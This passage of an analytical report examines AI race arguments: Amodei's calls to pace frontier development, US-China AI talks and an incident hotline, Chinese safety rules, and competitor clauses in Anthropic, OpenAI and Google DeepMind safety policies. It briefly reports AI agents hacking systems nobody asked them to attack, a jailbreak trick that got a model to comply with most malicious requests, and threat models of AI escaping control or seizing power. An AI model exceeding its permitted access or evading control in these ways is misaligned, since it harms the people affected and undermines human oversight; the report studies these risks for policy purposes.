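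The dispute cost Anthropic government business, which makes its stated reasons more believable, though the company also benefited from the publicity, which sent Claude to the top of Apple's app chart. The limit on surveillance protected Americans but let the company support foreign intelligence work. In the June essay, Amodei likewise accepted that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but saw "no justification for their use against Americans". Even so, he treated restraint as part of what the better side was defending, as the Catholic bishops had in 1983. He wanted every member of his proposed coalition of democracies to reject AI-powered repression and adopt similar safeguards.

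Others doubted the coalition itself. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called the plan "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argued that democracies weaken their claim to write the rules by building a system to exclude others, and that risks as large as the ones Amodei described would not stop at their borders. Amodei wanted the coalition to grow, ideally to include the whole world. But he also wanted to put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage, and a country that the coalition has cut off from advanced chips may not believe it is welcome to join.

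### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought it essentially impossible to slow its development, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down. In a new essay published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they made AI more capable. Puel (2026) noted the contrast in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

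Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

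Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and those countries would then try to reach mutually verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step. Amodei did not want to halt training, but he thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

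According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects got ahead, he argued, they would either run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, or avoid those risks and be able to "militarily dominate democracies". The first concern is about carelessness, and the second is mostly the security argument. Amodei put less emphasis here on the Chinese government's values than Anthropic's May paper did, although he still treated democracies as the side to protect.

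In the original race model, a leader that knows the size of its lead follows this rule only if it considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Amodei did not say a Chinese victory would be that bad, but his rule ignores any precautions the rival might take, which has much the same effect. The rule also makes his third step, an agreement with China, more important.

In May Anthropic estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead, and expected a lead of one or two years only if the government tightened its controls. By that estimate, American companies could not take the extra year or two that Amodei wanted without falling behind, unless they persuaded China to slow down too. He wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which is plausible for a short delay but much less so for a two-year one.

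### The replies

Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei, and Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also signalled agreement. Trump disagreed, telling reporters two days after the essay appeared, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to Garekar. He called the fears a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. He said the United States was leading China and was the world's most sophisticated country, but he did not argue that it deserved to win because it was a democracy.

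Other supporters of racing argued similarly. In an interview quoted in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium "because we'll lose the race to China". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instincts. Amodei had tried to avoid giving China an advantage by limiting any delay to the length of the American lead. The objection still has some force because nobody can measure that lead exactly. Estimates of a secretive rival can be badly wrong, as with the missile gap, and a company that slows by six months when its lead is only four months falls behind.

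David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, thought Amodei was seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Sacks wrote that a company with frightening unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that it had a selfish reason to do so because it would be liable for a damaging cyberattack. This is a good argument for unilateral restraint, but it does not answer Amodei's point that one company's delay would achieve little if the others carried on. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, so some kinds of coordination do need the government's permission.

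Like Sacks, the political scientist Dave Karpf suspected Amodei's motives, but he concluded that the government should regulate the companies, while Sacks wanted it to stay out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared his outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replied in a follow-up, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

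Bauschard, who teaches debate, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he wanted Amodei to say what China would be leading in. A better benchmark score is not enough to produce drones, which also require minerals, factories, energy and trained people. He also found a contradiction in the essay, because Amodei warned that AI might escape human control but assumed that a Chinese system would obey Beijing. Amodei had partly addressed this by describing loss of control and military domination as separate possibilities. It is harder to answer Bauschard's warning that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or sabotage American projects if they believed an American lead was about to become permanent.

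A lasting American lead also makes an agreement less attractive to China. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing would not accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place. They thought Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that bound both sides. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust. The 1963 test ban worked roughly this way, but its negotiators could rely on radioactive debris drifting across borders to reveal violations. Software leaves nothing comparable, so an AI agreement would probably need inspections or some way to monitor chips.

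### The incident hotline

On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and American officials had held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade consultations. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

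The Chinese official press kept a neutral tone. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the agreement in a few sentences without comparing the two political systems. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported Xi's statement that the technology must develop under human control. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) described Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" as a contrast even with Xi's position.

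The Chinese government stated its objection to a coalition of democracies in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "drawing ideological lines" and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. This position also serves China's interests, since American export controls are the main thing holding back its AI. Chinese leaders therefore have a strategic reason to sound cooperative, just as a leading country has a reason to say that its lead is good for everyone.

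The day after the White House announced the agreement, Trump rejected closer cooperation. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September he added that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" the technology, although he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on reviewing it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026).

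These positions are less contradictory than they sound. A hotline takes almost no time away from development, and it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. Joint limits on training, by contrast, might narrow the leading country's advantage. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, notes that the summit produced no major breakthrough but that some experts still valued such steps.

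By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to go further by sharing methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

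That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the hotline and again called for coordination with China alongside export controls. He proposed American laws that would include audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But he thought a complete pause was neither possible nor desirable. His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that people could build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if the company no longer believed this. His moral claim therefore helped rule out a pause but left room for a slowdown.

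In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) doubted that the company was being as cautious as this suggests. CA23 thought Anthropic's real plan was to race to build the most capable AI it could control and then use its lead to do safety research, but expected that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic could not delay for long without losing its lead, even if the United States as a whole could, and it would need its American rivals to slow down too.

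### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has described AGI as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only the starting point and superintelligence the final aim. Alibaba had already announced it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

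A 2017 Chinese government plan aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, but the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading existing technology through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasise applications, and warned that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

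Anthropic argued in its May paper that the Communist Party was highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It noted that the government had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the military was using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This is good evidence that Beijing wants advanced AI and will use it for war, but not that it has a state programme to reach superintelligence first. Anthropic itself warned that the word "race" could falsely suggest a finish line.

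China's focus on applications may also reflect a shortage of chips. Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories say that a lack of chips holds them back. The Chinese government might be putting applications first because it cannot lead at the frontier, and might change its priorities if it got more chips. If so, it would be a mistake to infer from its current priorities that it does not want to lead. American analysts made the opposite mistake in the late 1950s, when they assumed that Soviet leaders would build every missile they could.

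On present evidence, Rendall and colleagues seem right to doubt that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence, although individual Chinese companies are trying to build it. Bessent could still be right to predict that China would not pause if the United States did. Even if Beijing only wants to stay close behind, it would have reason to keep going when the United States stopped.

### What Chinese safety rules require

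The claim that Chinese companies are more careless is partly true, but China has stricter national rules than the United States on releasing chatbots to the public. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under official guidance from 2024, developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions and ensure it refuses at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer.

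Many of these rules protect the government more than the public. They require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit material that threatens the state, though they also prohibit discrimination, privacy violations and other ordinary harms. They do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a dangerous system for its own use without this assessment. In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies published a framework that warned about loss of control and about AI helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but it is voluntary.

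Anthropic concentrated on these more catastrophic risks. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on whether their models would help with such weapons. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models, so users can remove whatever safeguards exist. Both Anthropic and the American government have an interest in making Chinese models look bad, but the gap in this test is very large.

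This evidence is a reason to worry about what Chinese models might help people do. It is weaker evidence about which country would lose control of a powerful system, because the test measured whether models obeyed malicious users, not whether they pursued their own aims. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved American AI agents, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

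### How much time safety work takes

Some safety work takes little computing power. When OpenAI trained an early version of its GPT-3 model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, the extra training used less than 2 per cent as much computing power as the original training, according to figures it published in 2022. That share is close to the 1 per cent cost that Astral Codex Ten estimated for proposed safety laws, though the method cannot guarantee that a far more capable model is safe.

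Testing before release takes more time, though usually weeks or months. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to let the government review their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The same month, his administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their safeguards. Even after that delay, Trump was still saying in September that the United States was ahead.

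A release delay also sets a company back less than it seems to if the company keeps developing its next model in the meantime. Limits on training, however, slow the development of later models. Amodei's extra year or two would be far longer than a 30-day review, and a rival that did not slow down could use the time to catch up. The China argument is therefore a reasonable objection to a long unilateral slowdown, but a weak one to most testing and reporting rules.

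AI companies are often hurrying to beat rivals other than China. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and Musk's xAI as the rivals.

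## What AI safety commitments say about competitors

Most frontier developers have published policies describing what they will do before they train or release dangerous models. These policies can delay a company's products, whereas a speech warning about China has little effect on the company, so the wording of the policies is better evidence of how far rivalry weakens restraint. Several contain a competitor clause, which makes one of the company's duties depend on what other developers do.

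### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, and required higher levels for more capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so Anthropic would have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

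Even Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for rivals. The company could imagine loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version had a broader exception that depended on a rival's recklessness but not its character. If any other developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and urge the US government to regulate.

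In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separated the safeguards it planned to adopt whatever others did from a more demanding list that it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace for everyone, and the more responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

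Besides rivalry, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to tests that often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, to Washington's turn against regulation, and to the possibility that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic changed the policy before the harder of its safety levels applied. By its own account, it had managed the third level alone and at a reasonable cost, so no competitor had yet forced it to give up a safeguard.

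Three days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic let the Pentagon's deadline pass rather than drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It kept those limits without waiting for OpenAI or Google to adopt them, perhaps partly because refusing a customer costs money but does not slow research. Anthropic also described domestic surveillance as wrong in itself, whereas its scaling policy treats catastrophic risk as the sum of every developer's contributions.

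### Would stopping alone make the world safer?

The reasoning in the new policy resembles the argument for racing against a worse country, but it compares companies. Anthropic assumed that it is one of the more responsible developers. It did not mention China or compare political systems. The claim is mainly about careful practice rather than good aims, but any company can make it. If three developers each believe they are the responsible one, all three will keep going, and each can blame the other two.

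Whether the argument is right depends on how the risks combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 24 per cent, and the careful developer can reduce it to 20 per cent by stopping. Staying in the race makes the world safer only if the careful developer's research, example or lobbying cuts the rival's risk below about 16 per cent.

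The answer changes if only the first sufficiently powerful model matters. If each developer is equally likely to build it, the risk is 12.5 per cent with both in the race and 20 per cent with the careless one alone. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger when the danger is a single AI system seizing control than when it is terrorists getting help from whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

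In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, an Anthropic employee expected some people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew do to him so that he could not give in to the Sirens. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments, but conceded that it had been easy to mistake the policy for a binding promise.

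Staff had helped to create that impression. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published the essay "RSPs are pauses done right", which argued that responsible scaling policies were a better route to a pause than demanding one immediately, because they stated in advance when a company would have to stop. People who supported or joined Anthropic on that understanding had some reason to feel misled in 2026, even though the text had always contained the exceptions.

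In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI cautiously approved of the rewrite. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic's fear of less careful competitors would have helped to lower those competitors' safety standards.

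### The three cases in Appendix A

Anthropic has revised its scaling policy several times since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) still described it as the latest version on 6 November. The policy's competitor clauses are in Appendix A, which covers three cases.

The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or soon will, and automation is a plausible cause.

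If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. This duty no longer applies if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument.

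If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor is using a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could adopt that safeguard for about the same cost or less, then Anthropic must make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay anything.

None of these clauses requires a delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, even though Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The clauses also may not require a delay when Anthropic is unsure whether a case applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its judgment. Because the duties begin only with clear or strong evidence, a competitor's secrecy tends to leave Anthropic free to continue.

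Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause development in any circumstances, and in the July policy it promises to "strongly consider" pausing even outside the three cases. If it goes ahead partly because its own models add little to a danger that others already pose, it must explain its decision, publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

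If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report. This makes the argument harder to use casually. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-offering documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

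The policy does not define competitors by country, so the second duty could lapse if a single Chinese developer close to the frontier had no convincing safety case. Anthropic would find it hard to rule this out because few Chinese laboratories publish safety results.

### An imagined release

Imagine that Anthropic has finished training a highly capable model but needs four more months to make a strong case that it is safe. What the company must do depends on its competitors:

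| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What Appendix A requires |
|---|---|
| None will have a comparable model for a year | A delay of four months |
| The nearest one seems a year behind, but after two months it turns out to be close and careless | A delay of two months, then nothing |
| Two have comparable models, both with strong safety cases | A delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Two have comparable models, but only one has a strong safety case | No delay |
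| Their progress and safeguards are unclear | Probably no delay, though Anthropic must use its judgment |
| One has a better and affordable way to detect misuse | An effort to match it, with no required delay |

Anthropic's model has the same unresolved dangers whatever its competitors do. A supporter of the policy would reply that the danger to the world does change, because a careless competitor will release a comparable model anyway.

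The second row is the most vulnerable to a mistaken estimate of a rival. An AI company that wants to release a model has an incentive to conclude that a competitor is close behind, much as the US Air Force stood to gain from high estimates of the number of Soviet missiles.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

The first two cases may already be real. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic wrote in the public version of a risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in a private version it said the overall figure was plausibly above 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

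METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was much of the reason.

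Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's study does not quite settle the question, because it compared one year with the year before, while the policy's baseline is the fastest extended period of progress before AI contributed much to research.

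Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and therefore when its own duties begin. It has also changed the definition twice. Since July, steady progress has not counted as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend will probably stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That reasoning is fair, and it did not mention competitors. Still, a company that defines the threshold for its own duties can postpone them without claiming that a rival is close.

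Competition limited what the public could learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information secret may well make AI safer, and it also protects Anthropic's business. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check much of what METR found.

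### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities but allowed itself to reduce them if another developer released a comparable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

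The last condition gives some protection against a race to the bottom, but not much if the other developer has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then satisfy it with safeguards only slightly stronger than that developer's. The condition about overall risk is stricter, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had been met.

The two companies' commitments also differ in how they apply when a competitor is secretive. OpenAI's clause favors restraint in that case, at least on paper, because OpenAI has to keep its own safeguards if it cannot confirm that the competitor's are weak. Anthropic, in the same position, may lack the evidence that would trigger its duty to delay.

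In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other organisations did something similar. It did not list conditions like OpenAI's or cases like Anthropic's, so it is hard to say when a competitor's conduct would release the company from a promise.

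An older OpenAI promise, in its 2018 charter, did depend on a rival's values. The company said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the race models, this corresponds to very low enmity. But OpenAI would have to agree that the rival deserved to win, which may be hard for companies that consider themselves the responsible ones.

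The later clauses from all three companies concern how well competitors protect the public, not whether they are democratic, so a company could loosen its safety commitments in response to a competitor in San Francisco as easily as to one in Beijing. Since 2024, the companies have made their moral claims about China mostly in essays, speeches and submissions to government.

### Promises made since September

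In the first of the newer promises, Anthropic said it would let outsiders examine its safety practices on a lasting basis, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. The embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, and by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with some of them.

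Later in September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. An accord that covers several competitors weakens the excuse that competitors aren't taking the same steps. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that broke its word would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure rather than a legal penalty.

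Mowshowitz read the documents Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public and concluded that the company would accept evaluators even if its competitors did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also understood the company to be saying that its business would lose to rivals unless it got AI to improve itself.

A month later Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety progress was not good enough by January.

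Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The experiment is small, but it directly delays the use of AI to speed up AI development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

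Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Anthropic was therefore risking its own position against OpenAI and Google more than America's lead over China.

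Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading in a new stock proves little, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise does not support the idea that investors will punish a company for any delay.

Amodei thinks that restraint by one company can improve the others. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The idea behind this "Race to the Top" is that Anthropic can make careless competitors more careful, which is a reason for unilateral restraint that the February policy mostly lacks. It probably works better for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing risk reports, than for long delays.

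Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safeguards. He considers even Anthropic's own safeguards badly inadequate, so he thinks the gain in safeguards doesn't justify the race to superintelligence.

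The November actions are not yet part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, although Amodei hopes to formalise them. The laws he proposes would include audits and speed limits, and would block the training or release of models that become more capable without becoming safer. They would bind his American competitors too, and states could set stricter rules in most areas.

### If a rival seems to be catching up

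Some of these promises would no longer hold if there were a credible report that a competitor was about to catch up. The table groups them by what they depend on and whether outsiders can check them.

| Commitment | Type | Verification | Likely effect of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's basic safeguards | Unilateral | Partial, through risk reports and reviews | They stay, unless Anthropic revises the policy |
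| Appendix A, Anthropic in the lead | Unilateral, while the lead lasts | Weak, because it depends on a rival's progress | The duty ends |
| Appendix A, careful competitors | Reciprocal | Weak, because it depends on rivals' safeguards | The duty survives only if the new rival is careful too |
| OpenAI's safeguards | Unilateral, with a reciprocal exception | Partial, since OpenAI must announce a change | They stay if the rival has comparable safeguards |
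| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral at Anthropic | Strong inside the company | They probably stay, because they take little time |
| Six-week delay, 14-day wait and release pause | Unilateral | Possible, through the evaluators | Anthropic may cut them short |
| White House accord | Joint and voluntary | Depends on each company's openness | It weakens if one signatory breaks away |

The 1963 test ban handled this problem better. Each side could detect forbidden tests from outside the other's territory, and a country had to give three months' notice before leaving. Anthropic only has to publish a change to its policy by the day it takes effect, so a competitor might get no warning. A notice period would be a small burden on Anthropic and would give other developers more reason to rely on its promises.

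The Biological Weapons Convention resembles the White House accord because its members promised restraint without a reliable way to check on one another. The United States could accept this because it had already decided that it did not need germ weapons, but AI companies expect their next models to earn most of their money. They can accept a six-week delay on trust, but would find a two-year delay much harder.

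Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing verification. They can see whether Anthropic has started a training run or respected its 14-day wait, which outsiders could not see. But the company chooses to give them access, whereas the Soviet Union could not stop fallout from its nuclear tests from crossing its borders, where other countries could detect it. The evaluators also observe only Anthropic, while the clauses in Appendix A depend on what competitors are doing.

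If the same evaluators worked inside all six companies that signed the accord, they could report whether a rival was really close without revealing how its models worked. A company could then no longer drop a safeguard because of a rumour about another signatory. The evaluators would still know little about Chinese developers, unless those developers let them in too.

An agreement that developers could verify would also let them spend less on some safeguards. Anthropic recommends that companies with highly capable models defend them against the strongest attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as such threats. At present, each company has to protect its models from competitors as well as from spies and criminals, partly by keeping secret the information that would let competitors judge how far ahead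 it is.
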